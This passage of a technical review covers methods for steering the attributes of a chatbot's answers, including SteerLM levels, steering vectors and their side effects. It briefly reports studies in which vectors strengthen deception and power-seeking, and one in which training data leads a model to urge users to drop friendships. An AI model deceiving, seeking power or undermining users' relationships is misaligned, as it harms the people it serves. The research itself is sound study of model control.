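so the chatbot gets better at predicting each answer from the prompt and the levels together. Poor answers are useful here because the chatbot learns them as examples of low quality.

Finally, the chatbot writes new answers when asked for the highest quality level, the predictor rates them, and the chatbot trains on them too. The label is the rating an answer received, not the one requested, so a failed attempt at quality 9 might become an example of quality 6.

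Compared with training without levels, training with levels from human ratings raised the chatbot's total score, as judged by GPT-4, from 79.7% to 96.2% of ChatGPT's. These tests always requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. They show that levels help a model separate good answers from bad ones, but they don't test whether it can write at an intermediate level, such as 4 for humor.

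### Why a model may ignore the level

The third step doesn't check whether an answer written for humor level 3 actually has that level of humor, a weakness Wang and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2*. Training penalizes the chatbot only for predicting the example answers badly, and the levels may help little with that.

The five HelpSteer2 ratings, each from 0 to 4, have 3,125 possible combinations, so they give at most 11.6 bits of information about an answer. For an answer of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), that is less than 0.05 bits per token. The prompt and the preceding words usually provide far more information about the next word. They can also make the ratings redundant, since a joke in the first sentence already suggests that the answer will be funny.

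SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains the chatbot toward the distribution of answers that the levels imply. By Bayes' rule, this is

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

where a is the set of requested levels. P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary chatbot, with no levels in its input, would write answer y to prompt x. P(a | x, y) is the probability, according to the attribute predictor, that this answer has the requested levels. The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

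To approximate this distribution, the original SteerLM model writes ten answers to each prompt. Each answer gets a weight:

w = P(a | x, y) × P(y | x) / Q′(y | a, x)

Here Q′ is the probability the original SteerLM model assigned to the answer. Dividing by Q′ corrects for that model writing some answers more often than others. Training then compares each answer's share of the total weight with its share under the current model. If the current model gives three answers equal shares, and their shares of the weight are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, training makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely.

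Even a model that matched the formula perfectly could miss the requested level. Suppose a user asks for verbosity 1, but 90% of the ordinary chatbot's answers are at level 2 and only 10% are at level 1. The predictor gives a 70% probability of level 1 to answers that are at level 1, and a 15% probability of level 1 to answers that are at level 2. Multiplying each share by its probability gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so only 34% of the ideal model's answers would be at level 1. These numbers are invented, but some confusion between neighboring levels is realistic. Wang and colleagues' formula for turning ratings into probabilities assigns a predicted rating of 2 an uncertainty of about 0.4 in either direction.

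SteerLM 2.0 was trained and tested on only one set of levels, with complexity and verbosity at 2 and the other three attributes at 4. Its score on MT Bench, a test of multi-part requests, rose from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10, while its scores on two other tests of helpfulness fell slightly. MT Bench was also used to choose among saved versions of the model. The paper therefore offers a reasonable method for making a chatbot follow requested levels, but no evidence that the chatbot does so when the levels change.

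### Turning "less verbose" into a new level

A conditioned model takes levels as input, while a person giving attribute feedback asks for a change. To connect the two, a system could have the predictor rate the answer that the user has just read:

`helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:3`

When the user says "less verbose", the system lowers the last number and generates another answer:

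`helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:2,verbosity:2`

The system needs a measurement of the current level to subtract from, and a record of the level it last requested. If it requested verbosity 2 and the model produced 3, subtracting 1 from the measured level would just repeat the request for 2.

The text should also change in proportion to the change in the number. With five levels, the system can't request a change smaller than one level, which may be too much for "slightly less verbose". The levels may also shift in meaning between data sets. Answers in the original HelpSteer data averaged 497 characters and a verbosity rating of 1.53. In HelpSteer2 they averaged 1,493 characters and a rating of 2.00, so answers three times as long scored only about half a point higher. The prompts differed between the two data sets, and raters may have judged verbosity by how much detail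 each task needed.

The model writes a new answer instead of shortening the old one, unless the system includes the old answer in the prompt. A user who liked everything except the length could get an answer that omits a good example or adds an error.

None of the three NVIDIA papers on SteerLM and its data tested this kind of correction. If higher numbers reliably produce more of the attribute, a system could still find the right level by trial and error, much as RBA-Global does. An uneven scale would slow the search but wouldn't prevent it.

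### Tests that vary the level

The SteerLM paper includes two small tests of this kind. In the first, Dong, Wang and colleagues gave the model the opening messages of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke offensive answers. They requested four levels of toxicity and scored the answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1:

| Requested toxicity | Average score |
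|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The order is right, but the range is narrow. The first three-point increase also had about three times the effect of the last one.

The second test covered humor, with only two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humor level 9, but at level 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Its answers changed more gradually when it was asked for a good way to spend a day. It listed activities at low levels, added a cheeky remark at level 6, and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at level 9.

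Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, trained Llama 2 70B in a similar way and varied two attributes. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity increased the Flesch-Kincaid grade only from 8.5 to 9.1. That is a change of roughly 0.06 on the scale Chang and colleagues used, where 0.1 is about one school grade.

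The formula probably understates the change in complexity, which raters judged by how much expertise an answer required. In the paper's example, the simple answer describes gravity as a force that pulls things together, and the complex one mentions the curvature of spacetime. Length is much easier to measure, so the verbosity result is stronger evidence of control.

Each of these tests changed one attribute and scored only that attribute, so they can't reveal side effects. The models are also three years old, but the 2026 emotion model from Kim and Khalid, which also takes a requested level as input, had a similar problem. Its output moved in the right direction but much too little.

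### Labels in words

Levels can also be expressed in words. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on its own text, with each passage labeled "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" or "nontoxic". They assigned the labels by sorting the passages by Perspective score and dividing them into five equal groups. They then had the model generate more text under the label "nontoxic", labeled that text and trained the model again.

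An earlier method, Quark, did nearly the same thing but used arbitrary symbols for the five groups. Across 25 continuations of each prompt, the most toxic one had an average toxicity score of 0.148 with symbols and 0.082 with words. In a similar experiment on summaries, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with words to a standard RLHF model 50% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained with symbols. This is probably because the model has already learned roughly what "slightly toxic" means but has to learn a new symbol from scratch.

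This resembles training on graded feedback, but the tests used only the best label, so they don't show whether "slightly toxic" produces text between "nontoxic" and "toxic". The labels are also relative to the other passages in the pool, so as the model's writing becomes less toxic, a passage once labeled "slightly toxic" could move into a more toxic group.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label each chatbot answer for both harmlessness and helpfulness, as "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful" or "Harmful". They trained one model on these labels and a second on the same judgments written as numbers in the style of SteerLM, such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`. The model trained on words gave 49% more "Harmless and very helpful" answers than before training, and 50% fewer harmful ones. The model trained on numbers became less harmful mainly by becoming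 less helpful, for example by refusing to answer.

This is some evidence for using words rather than numbers, but it is little evidence about controlling two attributes separately. The tests again requested only the best combination, and the four labels form a single scale from worst to best. A user couldn't ask for slightly more helpfulness at the same level of harm unless the next label happened to mean that.

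Training on free-form comments that GPT-3.5 wrote about each summary did not improve the model. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, while its choices from a fixed list were more consistent.

### Conditioning during pretraining

All of these methods add control after a model has learned to write. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds control into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Its models, called Mancelle, have a separate input for a description of the text that comes next.

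The descriptions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics or patterns. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3, removed the unclear ones and grouped the rest, which produced a vocabulary of 844 units for the larger Mancelle model. Each segment of about 256 tokens comes with a short list of units present in it and units absent from it.

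One part of the model, the encoder, reads this list, and another, the decoder, writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output but cannot change it. To make the model rely on the list, the researchers cut documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and attached continuations from elsewhere. At those points, the previous text is a poor guide to what follows.

The lists also contain much more information than a few ratings. Twelve units chosen from 844 can carry up to 88 bits, or about 0.34 bits per token over a 256-token segment. That is more than seven times the maximum for the five HelpSteer2 ratings over the same length. Ignoring a list would therefore increase a model's training penalty more than ignoring the ratings would.

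Without steering, the model predicts its own list for the next segment. To steer it, a user mixes a requested list into the predicted one. The system can work out the requested list from examples of a concept or a one-sentence description.

The main control experiment compared a 412-million-parameter Mancelle model with a 399-million-parameter model that had only a decoder. Both trained on the same data. A language model scored answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the requested concept, addressed the user's instruction and read fluently:

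| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, list from examples | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Mancelle, list from a description | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| Decoder only, fine-tuned on each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Decoder only, prompted | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

Given only a description, Mancelle scored 0.69 points higher on the concept than the prompted control. This is a large gain in control, with some loss of quality. Mancelle also scored lower than the prompted control on a set of general ability tests (0.15 versus 0.22).

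The experiment doesn't show that the control has to come from pretraining. Both models later trained on conversations in which a hidden concept had shaped the replies. Mancelle received a list of units describing each reply, but the decoder-only model apparently received no explanation of why the replies were unusual.

Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an ordinary model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the same conversations, with an instruction about the concept in each prompt. Its concept score rose from 0.45 to 1.61, compared with 1.31 for the 3-billion-parameter Mancelle. They note that this test favored Pythia, because the instructions had the same format in training and testing. When Pythia instead received a SteerLM-style list of Mancelle's units with levels from 0 to 10, it scored 1.13, and Mancelle scored 1.10 when it received its list in a similar way. Fine-tuning can therefore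 produce about as much control as conditional pretraining. Castillo and colleagues' stronger argument for their design is that its control is harder to cancel with adversarial prompts.

### Strength and direction

Mancelle's units are present, absent or left out, so the model never trains on degrees. Users can adjust the strength only through the mixture, from 0 (the model's own list) to 6 (the requested list). The next table compares this with SteerLM's toxicity control. Each cell shows how much of the total change in the average score had happened by that setting:

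| Setting | SteerLM, toxicity | Mancelle-3B, from examples | Mancelle-3B, from a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of maximum | 56% | 2% | 3% |
| Two thirds of maximum | 81% | 29% | 40% |
| Maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A proportionate control would show 33% and 67%. SteerLM responded too early and Mancelle too late, probably because the requested units have to displace the ones the model predicts itself. If the curve has the same shape for every prompt, engineers can correct it by relabeling the settings, but the averages don't show whether it does.

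Requests for "less" caused another problem. Castillo and colleagues tried to remove a concept from answers that would normally include it. Reversing the signal for the concept worked best. A negative description instead pushed the model toward the concept, because the system responded to the concept but not the negation. A system built this way would need to separate a request for "less aggressive" into an attribute and a direction before using it.

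The concepts in these tests were also mostly topics, such as loans or ecological interactions. At full strength, Mancelle answered a question about the price of Kobe beef by discussing liquidity premiums and credit risk. Adding a topic to an answer is different from making the answer slightly more formal, and the scores measure only whether the concept was present.

### "More" and "less" in ChatGPT

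OpenAI added attribute controls to ChatGPT on December 19, 2025. Users could choose "more", "less" or "default" for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The choices apply across chats and work alongside the user's selected personality, custom instructions and saved memories, according to OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*.

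These settings are closer to three fixed levels than to attribute feedback. "Less" is relative to the default rather than to the last answer, so someone who still finds ChatGPT too warm on "Less" has no lower setting to choose. TechRadar's reviewer, in *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, would have preferred sliders.

OpenAI writes only that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style". At launch, Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* that it wasn't clear how much difference the settings would make. OpenAI does not appear to have published any measurement of this since. A basic test would run the same prompts on all three settings and have people judge how warm the answers are and whether they also become longer or more flattering.

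## Steering vectors: changing an attribute through a model's activations

Engineers can also change an attribute in a trained model by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. They don't need to retrain the model or add anything to the prompt.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 per token in Llama 3.1 8B), and the next layer computes new lists from these. The activations carry information about the text so far, including its topic and tone. A steering vector is a list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer strengthens an attribute, and subtracting it weakens the attribute.

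### The standard recipe

The usual way to find the vector is to compare a model's activations on texts that are high and low in the attribute. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, did this for 36 features of writing style. For a formal tone, they had the model answer everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under instructions to be formal and then under instructions to avoid formality. A second model threw out answers that didn't match their instructions. The vector is

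v = (average activation on formal answers) − (average activation on the other answers)

Both sets cover the same questions, so differences in topic should mostly cancel out. When the model later writes something new, the system drops the instructions and replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two formal answers are at (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two informal answers are at (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is then (2, 1). If the model's activation is (2, 3) at some point in a new letter, steering could change it as follows:

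| Request | Coefficient | Activation after steering |
|---|---|---|
| "Much less formal" | −1 | (0, 2) |
| "Less formal" | −0.5 | (1, 2.5) |
| None | 0 | (2, 3) |
| "More formal" | 0.5 | (3, 3.5) |
| "Much more formal" | 1 | (4, 4) |

The recipe gives the direction, but someone has to choose the coefficients. Doubling the coefficient doubles the shift in the activation, but after the later layers process it, the change in formality may not double. As with a conditioned model, the system also has to adjust from its last setting, so if the last draft used a coefficient of 0.5, "less formal" means a coefficient of about 0.

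Coefficients don't carry over between models either. In one experiment, Subbiah and colleagues rescaled every vector to length 1 and set the coefficient to twice the typical length of each model's original vectors. At the same layer, the coefficient was 58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Turning up the coefficient

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and tried coefficients from 1 to 20. On average, a behavior grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient rose, approaching zero at the largest values. The behavior probably fades because the text becomes too incoherent to express it.

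All of those coefficients were positive, so the experiment tested "more" but not "less". *The Steerable Self* covers both directions for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, in small Llama models. Of the methods it compares, adding a vector gave the most consistent response in both directions as the strength changed. Adding the vector at the best layer raised the judge's scores by about 25%.

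Across their 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the contrasting examples were and how well the vector controlled the behavior (r = −0.045). This may be partly because a larger gap makes the vector longer, and the coefficient rescales its length anyway. Whether the vector points in the right direction matters more.

Suppose the true direction for formality is (2, 0), but a handful of examples gives (2, 1). Steering then shifts the second number, which shouldn't move at all, by 1 at a coefficient of 1 and by 3 at a coefficient of 3. More examples average out such errors. As Bas and Novak added examples, the gap between the two sets shrank but steering improved. For a vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger sets kept improving at higher ones. Bas and Novak therefore recommend collecting more examples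 instead of looking for more extreme ones.

### Broad tendencies and exact words

The 50 behaviors fell into five groups. For four of them, Bas and Novak report average scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed the behavior:

| Kind of behavior | Steering vector | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
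| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth group, formatting, varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie.

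The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because character types and formatting peaked higher than personality traits in the paper's experiment on coefficients. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. Steered answers also averaged only 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones, so an answer could score highly for extraversion while largely ignoring the question.

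*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how control changes as a request becomes more specific. Its benchmark has 72 concepts at three levels of detail. A broad concept might be enthusiasm, a more specific one enthusiasm shown through celebratory emphasis, and an exact one the use of the word "hooray". A model judge gave each answer up to 4 points each for showing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

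These are averages over language features, personality and sentiment for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

| Method | Broad concept | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Averaged vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The vectors did as well as a plain instruction for broad concepts, but the averaged vector was almost useless for exact wording, even though Xu and colleagues had tuned its coefficient for each concept. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that prompting clearly beat the vectors even on broad concepts when the prompt included three examples.

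A likely reason is that the system adds the same vector at every token. That suits a quality that runs through the whole text, but "hooray" is a single word that needs one suitable moment. Subbiah and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Formal and informal tone were among the ten most steerable styles in both their models, while rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines, was among the ten least steerable.

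Steering vectors' failure to control exact wording matters less for attribute feedback than for other instructions. People giving this feedback ask for more or less of broad qualities such as formality, and they can use the prompt to request a particular word.

### Sliders that change word probabilities

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* describes sliders that look like controls for a steering vector but work on the model's output instead of its activations. Before choosing each token, the model computes the probability of every candidate twice, once with a phrase such as "in a formal tone" in the prompt and once without it. The slider then scales the difference:

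log p(token) = log p(token without phrase) + λ × [log p(token with phrase) − log p(token without phrase)]

The system rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the model behaves as if the phrase were in the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the effect. Suppose the next word is either "Hi" or "Dear", and adding the phrase to the prompt raises the probability of "Dear" from 50% to 80%. That probability would be 67% at λ = 0.5, 94% at λ = 2, and 20% at λ = −1. The method needs no contrasting examples, so users can make a slider from any phrase they type.

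The researchers compared this method with numeric instructions such as "formality: 2/7", using 35 attributes, 100 writing prompts and the model Qwen3-8B. A model judge rated each output from 1 to 7. The slope was 0.576 for this method and 0.306 for numeric instructions, where 1 would be a perfect match. A different judge gave similar slopes, 0.61 and 0.32. With three attributes active at once, the slopes fell to 0.432 and 0.259.

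The method gave a steeper slope on 30 of the 35 attributes. For "tense", the slope rose from 0.10 to 0.99. The five exceptions were agreeable, friendly, generous, active and warm, the last of which is one of the few attributes that ChatGPT's settings offer. For friendliness the slope fell from 0.34 to 0.10, and for generosity it was slightly negative. Chatbots are already friendly by default, so adding the word may change the probabilities too little for the slider to amplify.

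The slope also doesn't describe the slider people used. The test used seven levels of λ from −10 to 10, in steps of 3.33. Steering strength stopped increasing at about 3.33, so the finished slider runs only from 0 to 3, which is less than one step of the tested scale. Because it can't go below zero, someone who finds the default too formal can't use the "formal" slider to make the text less formal and would have to add a phrase such as "informal".

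Three of the paper's authors rated 126 outputs to check the second judge, which gave the slopes of 0.61 and 0.32. Their ratings agreed moderately with the judge's (κ = 0.41). Twelve other people used the system to reproduce target texts, such as a formal and persuasive email to a manager. Their texts met 3.61 of the 4 target preferences on average, compared with 3.31 when they used ordinary chat (p = 0.036). They also felt more in control, with an average rating of 6.25 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for chat. The system also had menus, switches and a map of earlier drafts, so these improvements can't be credited to the sliders alone, though people used the sliders for 86% of their adjustments.

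One participant said that when they asked the ordinary chatbot to halve a text, it cut the text to a fifth of its length. Another had to try a slider's maximum setting before they could make sense of the settings in between.

The paper reports no measure of fluency or accuracy, so the steeper slope could have come with some loss of quality. With three sliders active, the model also does five computations per token instead of one, although it can run them in parallel.

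### Several attributes at once

To make a text both more formal and more concise, engineers can average the steering vectors for the two traits, but this weakens each one. For example, the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which moves only half as far in each direction. Adding the vectors at full strength avoids this but disturbs the activations more. Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of combining two vectors on each of two models. Each trait scored 16 to 40 points lower out of 100 than when they steered for it alone. Only the methods that averaged vectors of equal length kept the text coherent. With four traits, most methods produced text with little or no sign of the requested styles.

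Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, replaced the separate vectors with a method called K-Steering. They trained one small neural network, a classifier, to recognize all of the attributes from the model's activations. To steer, the system computes

L = (average score for unwanted attributes) − (average score for wanted attributes)

and moves the activation in the direction that reduces L fastest:

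new h = h − α∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which L increases fastest. The gradient depends on the activation's current value, whereas an averaged vector pushes every activation the same way. If a sentence is already formal but too long, the push can be mostly toward conciseness.

Oozeer and colleagues tested combinations of one to three attributes, drawn from six conversational tones or ten debating styles, on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how much steering raised the probability that a separate classifier gave to the requested attributes. For tones on the model OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised it by 37 percentage points with one attribute, 21 with two and 9 with three, compared with 11, 13 and 4 for averaged vectors. K-Steering did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of model, data set and number of attributes.

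Those scores may overstate K-Steering's performance, because the classifier that measured success had the same design as the one used for steering. When a language model judged the texts, it picked the same winner as the classifier in only 10 of 15 cases, even though Oozeer and colleagues had chosen the cases where the classifier's scores differed most. When they applied both methods at every layer instead of one, neither was clearly better. K-Steering reduced the dilution but still lost much of its effect as attributes were added.

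The experiments provide little evidence about controlling how much an attribute changes. For each combination, the researchers searched for the largest coefficient that left the text coherent, so they tested something closer to "as casual and empathetic as possible" than to "slightly more casual".

### Vectors trained on comparisons

An averaged vector may represent a behavior that the model wouldn't produce. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, give an example from an earlier method, which reads the activations just after an answer letter in a multiple-choice question. One question asks whether to keep a hoard of buried gold secret, and the prompt already contains the answer "(A)", to keep it. When they let Llama 2 continue from that answer, it advised against keeping the gold, even with the method's vector added.

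Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization, learns the vector from pairs of complete responses to the same question. One response shows the target behavior and the other shows its opposite. The model itself stays fixed. The vector starts at zero, and training adjusts it to minimize

−log σ(R(target) − R(opposite))

where R(response) = β × log [P(response with vector) / P(response without vector)]

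This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward measuring how much the vector raises a response's probability. The constant β controls how far the steered model can drift from the original. Suppose β = 1 and the vector doubles the probability of the target response and halves that of the opposite response. The rewards are then 0.69 and −0.69, so the formula gives the target response an 80% probability of being preferred, and the penalty is 0.22. In a random half of the training steps, the system subtracts the vector and swaps the two responses, so that "less" gets as much training as "more".

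GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Training used only coefficients of 1 and −1, but Cao and colleagues also tried larger ones. One test question was whether the model would like to be US president. With a coefficient of 1, its answer described the office as respected and coveted, and with 2, the answer was that it definitely would. It declined at −1, and more emphatically at −2. This is only one question to a 2023 model, but it shows how comparisons that don't specify a degree can produce an adjustable control.

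The labels on these pairs record which response shows more of a named behavior, as in Guan and colleagues' training data, rather than which one a person prefers overall. A vector trained on overall preferences would point toward generally better responses, and a user couldn't tell what turning it up would change.

Xu and colleagues also tested RePS, a newer preference-trained vector. On Gemma, it did no better than averaging for broad concepts but far better for exact wording, where RePS scored 1.92 and averaging scored 0.09.

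*Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that learns, from tutoring dialogues, one steering direction shared by all tutors and a positive coefficient for each tutor that sets the steering strength. Longer utterances carried more weight in training, so at full strength the vector pushed the model too strongly toward continuing to talk. The researchers added a separate factor to scale the overall effect.

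### From "less" to a coefficient

All of these methods adjust a model after training, and a coefficient sets the size of the adjustment. To use them for attribute feedback, a system must turn a person's "less" into a suitable change in the coefficient. If a higher coefficient always produced more of the attribute, the system could search for the right value, as with SteerLM's levels. But in Bas and Novak's results, raising the coefficient past the peak gives less of the attribute, so a user who keeps saying "more" could drive the system further from the goal. Engineers would have to find the peak for each attribute and keep the search below it.

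The right coefficient may also depend on the task. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their coefficients on short questions, then had the models write emails and summaries. Some styles nearly disappeared, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. Different judges scored the two settings, which may explain some of the change. But a system that had learned how large a change "slightly" means in chat could still make a change of the wrong size in an email.

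Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, build the vector directly from users' corrections. When a user answers a first draft with "make it shorter", the system subtracts the model's activations on that draft from its activations on the revision. It averages these differences over the user's conversations, then adds the average to the model's activations when the user asks about something new. They tested this with 40 simulated users, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. A language model playing each user then judged answers on new topics. The best version of the method had an Elo rating of 1,605, compared with 1,364 for unsteered answers from Qwen3-8B, which implies it would win about 80% of comparisons between the two.

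Much of that gain may not have come from matching the vector to the user. In a test with five of the users, vectors from other people scored only 32 to 72 points lower than the user's own. The coefficient also came from validation data, not from the user's words. The vector could still reflect how much change the user asked for, because a revision after "much shorter" should move the activations further than one after "slightly shorter", but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

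The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses feedback to set the coefficient. It keeps a separate strength for each kind of preference, and raises that strength when the user rejects a suggestion, ignores it or gives it a low rating. The strength has an upper limit and decays without recent supporting feedback. Because the strength rises with repeated complaints, a user who wants a large change may have to complain several times, whereas telling a person "much less" once would be enough.

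## Side effects: when changing one attribute changes others

When someone asks a chatbot to be friendlier, its answers often seem less professional too. The two qualities may partly conflict, so that no answer could be fully both. The model may have learned from text in which friendly writers were rarely professional. Or the answers may be just as professional as before, but the judge scoring them mistakes warmth for a lack of professionalism. Researchers call systematic side effects entanglement, and these explanations make different predictions about it.

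If the side effects come from the meanings of the attribute words, similarity between definitions should predict which attributes move together, and the pattern should be much the same in every model. If they come from the training data, changing which traits appear together in the data should change the side effects. If they come from the judge, its scores for the same attributes should also move together on unsteered text, and the pattern should weaken with a different judge or when the judge rates one attribute at a time.

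### Creating a side effect on purpose

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested the training-data explanation. They generated 1,000 documents about a fictitious character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then trained a model to predict text from a mix of these documents and ordinary web text. Afterward the model showed neither behavior. When they trained it further on questions and answers that contained only the rubber-duck style, it also began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

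Across three such characters and two models, the behavior missing from the second stage appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It did not appear when the researchers left out either stage. Training on a similar but different behavior, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced it at most 10% of the time. Prompting the model to show one behavior was also enough to produce the other in 45% to 56% of answers.

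The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document paired the two. Searching only for documents that contain both traits can therefore miss the cause of a side effect.

This is good evidence that training data can cause entanglement. It doesn't show that ordinary side effects, such as those between formality and reading difficulty, arise in the same way. The characters were artificial, and the judge marked each behavior only as present or absent.

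Side effects also depend on how a model is trained on its data. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), a balanced curriculum left a model with almost identical internal representations of two copying tasks, while an imbalanced curriculum kept them nearly orthogonal. Training the model to refuse one task then affected the other more after the balanced curriculum.

Judges can also produce entanglement. Psychologists use the term halo for a rater's overall impression influencing separate ratings. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays and found halo when a model gave all its sub-scores at once. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut the halo by half. Trained human raters also show halo, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models' was worse. To reduce halo, the main runs in *Decision Models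 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) use one criterion at a time.

### A table of 67 behaviors

Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviors, including empathy, humor, thoroughness and caution with numbers, using about 50 pairs of prompts per behavior. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behavior they were built for, which left 52 for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

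For each vector, they found the widest range of coefficients that kept the text coherent and chose five evenly spaced values. The model answered 96 prompts four times at each value. The prompts included coding problems, angry complaints and borderline requests, because a behavior such as calming someone down can only appear when someone is upset. A larger model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always from 1 to 4. An entry in the table is

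effect of A on B = (average slope of B's score against A's coefficient) × (width of A's coefficient range)

Suppose the coefficient for thoroughness runs from −0.02 to 0.02, and the average score for humor falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.8. The slope is −5 and the range is 0.04 wide, so the entry is −0.2 points.

After correcting for the number of tests, Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in 33% of pairs of behaviors on the smaller Gemma model, 49% on the larger one and 50% on Qwen. Steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few exceeded one point. For example, steering the smaller Gemma toward clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. The method couldn't reliably detect changes below about 0.1 points, so it may have missed many smaller ones.

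A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each table. Answers at one end volunteer suggestions, give examples and build up background, while answers at the other are short, punchy and limited to what the user asked for. By one measure of how evenly the variation is spread, each table has about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when the researchers shuffled the entries. A control panel with 67 sliders would therefore offer far fewer than 67 independent choices. However, about half of the significant side effects come mostly from something other than the main pattern.

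The judge seems to have been responding to what the longer answers contained rather than to their length. The vectors that drive the main pattern most strongly also lengthen answers most (correlations of 0.93 to 0.94), but a model based on length alone explained only 11% to 19% of the variation in the table. The main pattern also remained when Ong and colleagues corrected every score for the judge's usual reaction to length.

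Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. This control was very small, but it suggests that the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction.

The judge doesn't seem to be the main source of the side effects either. On text from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern in its scores explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. It also rated each behavior separately, and a second judge from another model family largely agreed with it (a rank correlation of 0.93). The check against human judgment was much weaker. One author rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors, starting from a language model's draft ratings, and the agreement met the researchers' own standard on only four behaviors.

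Overlapping definitions explain even less, since the wording of the scoring instructions accounted for only a few percent of the variation. Pairs of behaviors that rarely occur together in ordinary text were no more common among the significant side effects than among all pairs. By elimination, training looks like the most likely source, although Ong and colleagues didn't test it.

### Pairs with opposite effects

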